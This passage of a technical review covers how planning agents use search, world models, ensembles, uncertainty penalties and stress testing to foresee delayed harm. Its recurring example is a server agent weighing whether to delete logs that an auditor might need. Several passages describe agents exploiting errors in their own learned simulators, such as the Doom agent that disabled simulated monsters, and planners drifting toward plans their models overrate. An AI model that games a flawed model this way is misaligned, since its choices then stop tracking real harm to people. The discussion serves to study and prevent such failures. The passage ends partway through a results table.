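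AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also plays chess and shogi, uses a different bonus:

$$c\,P(s,a)\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the probability that the trained policy gives to the action. Using this probability lets the search skip hopeless moves, but it can also make the search miss good moves that the policy rates as unlikely. If the server agent's policy gives "find out who audits this server" a probability of 0.001, that action's bonus after 1,000 passes is only about 0.03, so the search will probably never try it while other actions average 0.8.

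The method is also worse at finding rare problems outside two-player games. In Go, the search simulates an opponent who picks the replies that hurt the player most, so it concentrates on the most dangerous replies. The server has no opponent, so an audit turns up only as often as the world model generates one. If that happens in one rollout in a hundred, a search of 50 rollouts has about a 60% chance of never including an audit. Game programs also had an easier start. As Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) point out in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game, which are a perfect model of that game.

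### How language-model agents search

A language-model agent can run the same kind of loop in words. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, a system for completing tasks on websites. It is essentially model predictive control with language models in each role. One model proposes several actions, such as clicking "Electronics", clicking "Office Products" or typing "Disk" into the search box, and then removes the irrelevant ones. A world model briefly describes how each remaining action would change the page. A language model then rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several ratings for each action. It takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

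An agent can instead search on the website itself, trying an action and going back if it doesn't help. That works in a test environment that researchers can reset, but a real website may not let an agent cancel an order or reopen a deleted account. Gu and colleagues compared the approaches on three sets of web tasks and could run the tree search only on VisualWebArena, the only set whose sites could be reset.

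| Success rate (%) | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search on the site itself | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, specially trained small model | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer, same small model untrained | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |

Simulation recovered most of the benefit of searching on the real site in much less time. On the shopping tasks, an agent without look-ahead took 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. The gains are real but come from small samples, with 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web and 104 from Mind2Web-Live. They also depended on the world model. With the untrained small model, WebDreamer did slightly worse than no look-ahead on two of the three sets. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scoring model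 rate the proposed actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared.

The most discouraging result for foreseeing delayed harm is that WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead, and got worse at two and three. To simulate a second step, the language model has to predict what the agent would do next, and it tended to predict a helpful action even when the simulated page didn't offer one. This made every plan seem to be going fairly well, so the scores no longer separated good plans from bad ones. The scores also measured only progress on the task, so they would not have reflected side effects.

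By 2026, researchers had combined language models with most of the older search methods. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tree search, including Monte Carlo tree search, as a common way to plan with a pre-trained language model as the world model. But some recent systems use the language model to set up the search rather than to predict each step. In *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a small Python function for each type of household action, such as opening or picking something up, and turns the instruction into a checklist of conditions. A conventional search program then looks for a sequence of actions that meets every condition, starting with the partial plans that have the fewest unmet conditions.

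In a simulated home, the version of TESS built on a GPT model completed 71.4% of tasks with unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.8% for the best other method without task-specific training. On unfamiliar types of task, both completed about 75%. With a reliable simulator and a correct checklist, the program can find plans that are sure to work, whereas a plan written directly by a language model may fail.

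TESS is fast because it limits what the agent considers. The agent stops exploring the home once it has seen every object the goal mentions, and another language-model filter removes actions that seem irrelevant. This is a practical answer to Dennett's problem of endless implications, but it defines relevance by the task. A plan counts as finished when it satisfies the checklist, whatever else it changed. A server agent built this way would explore until it found enough files to delete, with no reason to find out who reads them.

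Other systems learn while they search. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* starts without the rules of a game, predicts in words what each available action would do, and revises its own written rulebook as it plays. At its peak, it won 54% of its Minesweeper games, compared with 26% for an untrained agent that had the true rules. But Wang and colleagues also trained the underlying model on the results of its games, so the improvement can't be attributed to search alone. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) relies more on training. Its method rewards a language model for accurately predicting the results of its actions, which improved the model's performance in household text games and customer-service tasks.

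### When the agent decides whether to simulate

WebDreamer's program runs a simulation before every action, so the language model doesn't choose when to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested what happens when the agent makes that choice. The paper reports results for nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Each could consult a simulator before acting.

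The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding things in a simulated house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try up to three actions in the copy, see images of the result, and then decide what to do in the real environment. Qian and colleagues ran every model without the simulator, with the option of using it, and with an instruction to use it before each real action.

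| Model | Success without simulator | Simulator optional | Simulator required | Episodes with at least one call when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
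| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with an optional simulator than with none. The drops were up to 5% according to the paper's abstract, but Llama-4-Maverick dropped 8 percentage points in the detailed results. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one and two points. Each model attempted each of roughly 680 episodes only once per condition, so gains that small could easily be due to chance.

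The models also answered multiple-choice questions about space and position in images. The simulator here was Wan2.1, a video generator that produced pictures of scenes the model described. Five of the nine models called it on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. Access to it changed average accuracy by no more than a point. Some of the generated images were confusing, so ignoring the generator may have been sensible. Usage was this low only on these questions, not on the agent tasks, where the simulator was reliable.

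Qian and colleagues estimate that the agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. They studied 60 cases by hand to work out why simulation helped or hurt, then had GPT-4o classify the rest. GPT-4o's main explanation matched the human one in about 82% of those 60 cases. In the agent tasks, the models often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. On the image questions, they tended to simulate the answer they already favoured, and a plausible picture could make them more confident in a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing possibilities and comparing them, as WebDreamer's program forces its language model to do.

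The simulator in the agent tasks was exact, so the failures there came from agents not requesting predictions at the right moment or not using them well. Better world models alone would not fix these failures.

The turn limit makes the results harder to interpret, though. Episodes could last at most 15 turns, and a simulation appears to have counted as a turn. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it averaged 12.3 simulations in episodes of 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for real actions. Its fall from 27% to 4% may therefore be due more to running out of turns than to misreading the future. Qian and colleagues don't think episode length was a main cause, but all nine models had longer episodes when simulation was compulsory. The limit may also have hurt Llama-4-Maverick in the optional condition, where it averaged almost five simulations per episode. Qian and colleagues also found that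 episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, as one would expect if agents simulate more when a task is hard.

The percentages in the January study are probably out of date, because models have improved a great deal since then, but no replication with newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey from April, repeats the warning but also describes MCP-Cosmos, in which agents became more successful by simulating the use of software tools and refining their plans before acting. Qian and colleagues expect training to help, provided it rewards useful simulations but not indiscriminate ones.

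### Why search amplifies errors

Suppose an agent uses a world model to compare ten plans, all of which are worth 0. The model estimates each plan's value with a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 1.5 with ten plans, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. So the more plans the agent compares, the more it overestimates the one it picks.

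This effect is known as the optimizer's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. As *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains, it follows from Jensen's inequality. Writing $\hat{v}_k$ for the estimated value of plan $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat{v}_k\right] \geq \max_k \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{v}_k\right]$$

Even if the estimate of each plan's value is unbiased, the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best plan.

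Plans usually do differ in value, and then searching can still help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-looking of $K$ options overstates its true value, leaving aside any error that all the estimates share:

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the options, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is about 1.54 for ten options. If $h^2$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, the best-looking of ten plans appears to be about 1.54 above average but is really about 0.77 above average.

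Searching more plans can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the server agent knows that compressing the logs is worth exactly 8. It also considers some unusual plans that are really worth 5 each, but its estimates of those have errors with a standard deviation of 3. With one unusual plan, there is a 16% chance that it looks better than compressing. With ten, the chance that at least one does is 82%, and with 100 it is practically certain. Each time this happens, the agent picks a plan worth 3 points less than compressing.

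This is a realistic worry because a world model tends to be least accurate about actions that are rare in its training data. A search that covers more plans will include more of these rare actions.

A model's errors don't have to be random for this to happen. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a shooting game based on *Doom*, in which it had to dodge fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing properly, so it did extremely well in the simulation and badly in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the simulation more random, so that the trick stopped working reliably. Their agent exploited the model's errors during training rather than by searching before each move, but both methods favour any plan that the model overrates.

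*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that language models used as simulators can generate plausible but wrong consequences, which an agent then learns to exploit. According to *From Control to Foresight* (2026), the futures they simulate may also be too optimistic or leave out critical dependencies. Suppose a language model leaves the auditor out of half of its rollouts. Deleting the logs looks best in exactly those rollouts, so an agent that picks the best-looking rollout will tend to pick one without an auditor.

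Letting the agent act only when a plan looks good enough doesn't remove the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a single harmful change whose true value is −1, estimated with a standard error of 1. The change looks beneficial about 16% of the time, and in those cases the estimate is too high by 1.53 on average, even though the average error over all cases is zero.

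Testing the chosen plan again in the same world model doesn't help much either, because the errors that made it look good are still there. Human researchers make this mistake too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) sampled 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy, such as where to resettle refugees. All but two judged the policy with a model estimated from data, which tends to exaggerate the policy's benefits.

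An agent can correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards the average, with larger corrections for less reliable estimates. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this doesn't change which plan comes first, but it helps the agent judge more accurately whether that plan is good enough to carry out. If they differ in reliability, it can also stop a poorly understood plan from ranking above a well-understood one. To make these corrections, the agent needs to know which of its predictions are unreliable. One way to find out is to simulate the same plan in an ensemble of different models, since a plan that exploits one model's mistake will often look worse in the others.

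## Running many simulations and deciding when they disagree

Suppose the server agent has five world models instead of one, and each gives a probability that an auditor will want the deleted logs at step 200. Two of the estimates are 0, and the others are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.6. In the model that gives 0.1, the audit is a matter of chance. The gap between 0.1 and 0.6 is a different kind of uncertainty, because those two models can't both be right about the same server.

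Uncertainty from chance is *aleatoric*, and uncertainty about which model is right is *epistemic*. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, attribute the first to randomness in the system itself and the second to a lack of data. With unlimited data, epistemic uncertainty should vanish, but a die roll would stay just as unpredictable.

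The average of the five probabilities is 0.144, which is also what five models in perfect agreement on 0.144 would give. To tell these cases apart, we can split the variance in two:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[\text{Var}(Y \mid i)\right]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid i]\right)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the audit happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $i$ is a model picked at random. Under model $i$, which gives the audit probability $p_i$, $Y$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which averages 0.070 over the five models. The variance of the five probabilities is 0.053. So disagreement between the models accounts for about 43% of the total variance, but would account for none if every model gave 0.144.

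### How an ensemble measures disagreement

A single network can learn to predict how random an outcome is, but that prediction doesn't include uncertainty about the network itself. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values in situations unlike the training data. Their method, PETS, estimates uncertainty about the model with an ensemble of networks. They point out that the components of PETS already existed, but later work on robot control builds on the method.

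1. Record what the robot did and what followed. For each of five networks, draw a training set of the same size from this record, putting each example back after drawing it.
2. Train each network to predict a range of possible next states, with a mean and a variance.
3. For each candidate action sequence, start 20 simulated copies of the robot. Assign each copy to one network and run it forward, drawing every next state from that network's predictions.
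4. Average the rewards over all the copies to score each sequence, then act and replan as in model predictive control, adding each result to the record.

Copies that share a network differ only by chance, so the spread within each such group measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between the groups' averages measures epistemic uncertainty. Separating them this way requires each copy to keep its network for the whole rollout. PETS also has a version that picks each copy's network again at every step, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

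The resampling in the first step leaves out about 37% of the recorded examples for each network. If the record contains a single audit, there is about a 90% chance that some of the five networks trained on it and others didn't. Their predictions about audits will then probably differ, which signals that there is little data on audits.

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated control tasks. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, both of which train a policy without a world model. Ensembles of networks that predicted a range did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and single networks that predicted one exact outcome did worst.

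PETS represents disagreement between its networks but doesn't penalize plans for it. Its planner averages each plan's scores across the networks, so it will choose a plan that scores disastrously under one network if the scores under the other four are high enough.

### Penalties for doubtful predictions

An agent that learns only from a fixed record can't correct its mistakes by acting in the real world, so it may settle on a plan that looks good only because its model is wrong. In 2020, two teams tried to prevent this by penalizing plans that relied on doubtful predictions.

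Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in situation $s$, and designers choose the weight $\lambda$. If $u$ never underestimates the error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's expected return in the penalised simulation can't exceed its real expected return. In practice nobody has an estimate that good, so Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee.

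A predicted standard deviation is one network's estimate of how random the outcome is, so a penalty based on it is not a penalty on disagreement between networks. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accordingly labels this penalty "Max Aleatoric".

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) does use disagreement, which it measures as the largest distance between the predictions of any two of its four networks. When that distance passes a threshold, the rollout ends in a state named HALT, which carries a heavy penalty and which the agent can't leave. Under MOPO, by contrast, an agent can pass through a doubtful region if the reward beyond it outweighs the penalty.

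Yu and colleagues also tried a disagreement penalty in their own system, and no penalty at all. These are average returns, where higher is better:

| Penalty | Half-cheetah runs | Walker walks | Half-cheetah must jump | Ant must run at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

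In the first two tasks, the record came from robots doing the same task as the agent. The penalties mattered most in the last two, where the record came from robots running straight ahead, so the agent had to do something the record didn't show.

The jumping result is weaker evidence than it looks, because returns without a penalty varied enormously between runs, and the older algorithm that MOPO extends, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971. The ant result is cleaner evidence, because the older algorithm failed on that task too, scoring 14. Even with the penalty, though, the ant managed an angle of 45 degrees but not 60 or 90.

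MOReL had the best score in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. More importantly for planning, a policy's score in MOReL's pessimistic simulation never rose far above its score in the real environment. Without this pessimism, performance on three of the four robots could fall after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which Kidambi and colleagues take as a sign that the policy was exploiting the model.

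Neither penalty measures harm. MOReL's distance covers the whole predicted state, so a server agent built this way might halt because its models disagree about timestamps. It might also delete the logs if its models agree on how that would affect auditors, even if the effect is harmful. Disagreement can also be used to encourage an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes Plan2Explore, which rewards an agent for going where its models disagree, since it has the most to learn there.

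### Newer robots and language-model agents

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to epistemic uncertainty and runs the resulting policies on real robots.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) presents LucidWM, a system meant to measure uncertainty without the computation that several models require. It keeps a prediction separate from the amount of evidence behind it, since a forecast of 50% could come from a thousand observations or from none. It gives each simulated step a degree of trust and multiplies these values together along the rollout. Acting on these trust values cut the number of steps to the goal from 362 to 190, a large gain, though in a single controlled navigation test.

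Weighting outcomes by trust could be risky when the harm is delayed. If every simulated step has a trust of 0.99, trust falls to about 0.13 after 200 steps. An agent that multiplied each future loss by the remaining trust would shrink the 100-point loss from the audit to 13.4, and a discount factor of 0.99 would shrink it again to 1.8. The agent would then delete the logs even if the audit were certain. Subtracting a penalty for doubt, as MOPO does, doesn't shrink losses as trust falls.

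Language-model agents often handle chance badly. *PlanU* (2025) finds that most existing language-model decision-making methods don't explicitly account for uncertainty in the environment. One planner it describes, RAP, queries its world model several times and keeps the most frequent outcome as the next state. If an audit has a probability of 0.1, the most frequent outcome is nearly always "no audit", so more queries make an audit less likely to appear in the rollout.

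*CoE* (2026) adapts the split between chance and disagreement to text. It groups the answers of several language models by meaning, then measures how much each model's answers vary and how far each model is from the average across models. The second measure detects cases where each model is confident but the models contradict one another.

The reasons agents give may also carry information that a vote loses. In *DiscoUQ*, Jiang (2026) had five agents answer benchmark questions and used features of their disagreement, such as how much their evidence overlapped, to estimate whether the group was right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, against 9.8 for the best comparison method. Jiang's method was only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.802 compared with 0.791 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. All five agents ran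 on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, and the questions had known answers, so the test doesn't show that agents can recognise when they are unsure what an action will lead to.

An agent can also use uncertainty to decide when to stop simulating and try an action for real. In *MLE-World* (2026), a language model predicts how a machine-learning experiment will turn out, and the agent uses the probability of the most likely outcome to decide whether to run it. The training data include failed runs, because a model trained only on successes would be least accurate about faulty programs. This approach suits experiments whose main drawback is the computing time they take, but not actions that can't safely be tried as a test, such as the server agent deleting the logs.

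### Why ensembles work for weather

Weather forecasting is a good example of ensembles working in practice. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has used them since 1992. Its physics-based ensemble has one forecast that starts from the best estimate of current conditions and 50 that start from slightly altered versions of it. The alterations account for measurement errors. Forecasters also vary the model's physics slightly because its equations are approximations. If 15 of the 50 altered forecasts show rain in Paris on Friday, the raw probability of rain is 30%.

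Forecasters can check an ensemble's probabilities by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed. Over many forecasts of a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time, and errors should be larger on average when the ensemble's spread is wider. Early ensembles were often too narrow, so the real weather fell outside their range too often. These comparisons let forecasters find this fault and correct for it.

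Machine-learned ensembles have benefited from the same records. Google DeepMind trained GenCast on four decades of reconstructed weather. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) tested it on 2019, using a score that rewards a forecast for placing probability close to what happened. GenCast beat the European centre's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. In July 2025, the European centre began running its own machine-learned ensemble, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

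A weather service forecasts the same quantities for thousands of places every day and can check its forecasts within about two weeks. The forecasts don't change the weather, and meteorologists largely agree on which variables matter. Social decisions tend to lack all of these advantages. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) argues that AI does well in structured settings but is often limited where social, political and ethical complexities are hard to quantify.

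Even a decision that recurs may not recur often enough to rule out a wrong model. Suppose the server agent has deleted logs on 20 comparable servers without an audit. If the true probability of an audit is 0.02, the chance of this record is 67%. If it is 0.1, the chance is still 12%, so the record doesn't rule out the more worrying model. If the probability is 0.1, the chance of 100 deletions without an audit is only about 0.003%, but a government can't make 100 comparable attempts at a new law or a war.

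### Plans that do tolerably in most futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents a method for making decisions under *deep uncertainty*, where analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, which models to use, what probabilities to assign or how to value the outcomes. Averaging over models is hard to justify under those conditions because it needs weights that nobody can supply.

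Their method, robust decision making, begins with four lists: the actions available now, the uncertain factors outside anyone's control, how these might interact, and the measures different people would use to judge the result. A computer combines them into hundreds to millions of scenarios. People look at maps of how each plan performs across the scenarios and propose improvements, and the computer then searches for futures in which the improved plan does badly.

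The aim is a robust plan, which Lempert and colleagues define as one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and value systems. Robust plans often adapt as new information arrives. In their main example, global sustainable development, no fixed near-term strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies with milestones. They then examined the futures in which one of these, the "safety valve" strategy, performed worst.

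For the server, an analyst could simulate thousands of futures with different audit dates and probabilities. Counting the loss as 100 points and keeping γ at 0.99, deletion does worse than compression whenever

$$100\,p\,\gamma^t > 2$$

The later an audit comes, the more likely it has to be for deletion to be the worse choice. The threshold probability is about 0.03 for an audit at step 50, about 0.05 at step 100, and 0.15 at step 200. At step 400, deletion is better even if the audit is certain. This suggests an adaptive plan of compressing the logs now and deleting them once an auditor can no longer ask for them.

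Stating the conditions for failure like this is often more useful than giving a single score, because people can check the conditions. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method's purpose as making better decisions under deep uncertainty rather than better predictions. However, the share of simulated futures in which a plan fails is not the probability that it will fail, because analysts choose the ranges to simulate and can make failure look rare by including many harmless futures.

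RAND has used the method on real planning problems. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, tested ways of choosing a mix of munitions and found one strategy that was robust across a wide range of plausible futures. This result comes from simulations, so it can't show that the strategy would do better in an actual war.

### Choosing a rule

After running all five models, the server agent needs a rule for choosing an action based on their predictions. The table gives the value of each action according to each model, with γ = 0.99. *Regret* is how much worse an action is than the best available one if a given model is right.

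| Audit's probability | Delete | Compress | Regret if it deletes | Regret if it compresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 9.73 | 8 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 8.66 | 8 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 1.96 | 8 | 6.04 | 0 |

With the same predictions, the agent's choice depends on the decision rule. Deletion has the higher average, 8.07 to 8, and wins a majority vote of the models, four to one. Under a worst-case rule, which compares the lowest value for each action, compression wins by 8 to 1.96. Compression also wins under minimax regret, which picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, because the agent risks losing 2 points by compressing and 6.04 by deleting.

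The argument for averaging is that it scores the most points over many decisions if the weights are right. Here, its choice of deletion depends heavily on the models in the ensemble. If the highest estimate were 0.63 instead of 0.6, or if the designers dropped one of the two models that estimate 0, the average would favour compression. Deletion's advantage of 0.07 points seems a poor reason to accept a possible regret of 6.04. Subtracting even 3% of the standard deviation of deletion's five values from its average would reverse the choice.

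The cautious rules are also fragile, because a single model can determine what they choose. Suppose the designers add a sixth model, however far-fetched, in which compression corrupts the files and is worth −20, while deletion is worth 10. Both the worst-case rule and minimax regret would then choose deletion. If the optimistic models are right, caution also gives up 2 points each time the agent faces the choice, which adds up to 2,000 points over a thousand choices.

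The agent may be able to avoid the choice by finding out more. If the five models are equally credible, learning which one is right is worth up to 1.2 points, because the agent could then delete if it is one of the first four and compress if it is the fifth. Kumar and colleagues call a step like this an epistemic action. Asking the other teams who audits the server is worthwhile if it answers the question and loses fewer than 1.2 points.

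None of these rules helps if every model leaves out the auditor. If the training record contains no audits, resampling it can't produce one, so all five models will probably estimate the chance of an audit as 0. Different language models may also share the omission if they were trained on similar text. Deletion is then worth 10 in every model, the models show no disagreement about audits, and every rule leads to deletion. Adding more models of the same kind would only make the agreement look more convincing, so the designers would have to find the missing variable some other way.

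## Searching for harmful outcomes nobody expected

A simulation can miss a harm because its model leaves out something important, such as the auditor, or because the harm is so rare that no rollout happens to include it. Extra rollouts only help with rare harms, and they help slowly. If an outcome has probability $p$ in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ independent rollouts is

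$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 1,000 rollouts, an agent has a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 outcome but only a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 outcome. It would need about 300,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer one. Harms that rare still matter when many copies of an agent face the same choice. A million deletions, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, would cause ten disasters on average.

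### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing adds an opponent to a simulation, like the one a search plays against in Go. The opponent is a search procedure that controls whatever the simulation would normally leave to chance, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles, and is rewarded for making the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

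A search with that much control can nearly always cause a failure, but many of the failures are useless to know about. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid it, and it hardly ever happens. So they look for the likeliest path to a failure. If $x_t$ is the random disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the situation, the search tries to maximize

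$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

among the paths that end in failure. It does this by collecting a reward at each step:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the simulation ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a large bonus, and $d$ measures how far the simulation stayed from failure, such as the distance between two aircraft at their closest. Without $d$, the reward wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a wide one, so it couldn't guide the search toward a failure until the search found one by chance. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities, so the search favors more likely paths.

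Suppose deleting the server's logs does damage if an auditor asks for them (probability 0.02) and the backup has also failed (0.05). That path has a probability of 0.001, and the natural logarithms of its two probabilities add up to −6.9. Another path to the same damage needs three unrelated accidents, each with a probability of 0.01, so its probability is one in a million and its logarithms add up to −13.8. The search would report the first path.

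The aircraft system was ACAS X, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. In 2018, the aviation standards body RTCA accepted it as the successor to TCAS, the system then in use. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes received as finished software, without access to their internal state, so they searched over seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same events, so the search could return to an earlier moment by replaying them. They used a version of Monte Carlo tree search to decide which seeds to try next.

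In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. These aren't accident rates, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered them toward worse outcomes. On the same two-aircraft encounters, with equal computing time, tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

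In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they kept converging without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults. Other near-collisions happened because two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, which made a correct instruction to climb dangerous.

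The same search can compare two systems by looking for encounters in which one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for each kind of failure and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. This agrees with much larger random-sampling studies, in which the risk of a near-collision was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X.

Researchers have since applied the method to autonomous vehicles and flight software. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. This approach used less computation than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) tested the software that predicts an aircraft's route. In one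 failure, a predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past the point where it should have ended.

When the search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may not have been thorough enough to find it. Someone also has to define failure in advance. That is easy for aircraft, but harder when the harm is one nobody expected. A designer who can write "it counts as a failure if someone asks for a deleted log" has already anticipated that an auditor might ask for it.

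### Following the consequences of advice

A language model can start from the other end. Given an action, it can list what might follow, without anyone having said what a bad outcome would look like. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a system that does this for advice. The model answers a user's request, and the system then works out what might happen if people acted on the answer:

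1. A language model lists events that the advice could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on, level by level. An event can have several causes, so the result is a graph.
2. The model rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its delay as days, months or years.
3. The expansion stops at a maximum depth, or earlier if every event at the current level has a low likelihood.
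4. The system ranks the events by likelihood and severity, keeps the top few, and asks which groups of people each one would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities.
5. The model describes each group's likely concerns.
6. The model that gave the advice receives these concerns with a summary of the main events, and revises its answer.

The system can repeat the process on the revised answer. Sun and colleagues also trained models to prefer the revised answers to the originals, so that the models could give similar advice without running a simulation each time.

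This design is better suited to finding harms that are likely but not obvious than to finding rare ones. It ranks events lower for being unlikely, and it stops searching when every event at a level is unlikely, even if one of them is a catastrophe. Adaptive stress testing also favors likelier paths, but it runs for a fixed time or number of simulations and will report even a very unlikely failure if it finds no likelier one.

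To test whether the system could spot indirect harm, Sun and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 100 prompts about subjects such as education, work and relationships, which people then checked. The prompts contain nothing openly harmful, but acting on the answers could hurt someone. The system beat the comparison methods by over 20% at identifying such harm.

That gain is encouraging, but the test somewhat favors the system. Before labelling a prompt, the annotators read a language model's account of the prompt's possible long-term consequences and judged whether the reasoning made sense, so the labels probably lean towards harms that this kind of reasoning can find. The overall accuracy gain also doesn't show how many harmless requests the system flagged.

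Sun and colleagues then took 100 prompts from each of three existing safety benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the system's answers with those from three other methods: reasoning step by step, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model debate. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the system won, then the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

| Model giving the advice | Compared with | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
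|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | Step-by-step reasoning | 95 / 1 | 83 / 9 | 61 / 28 |
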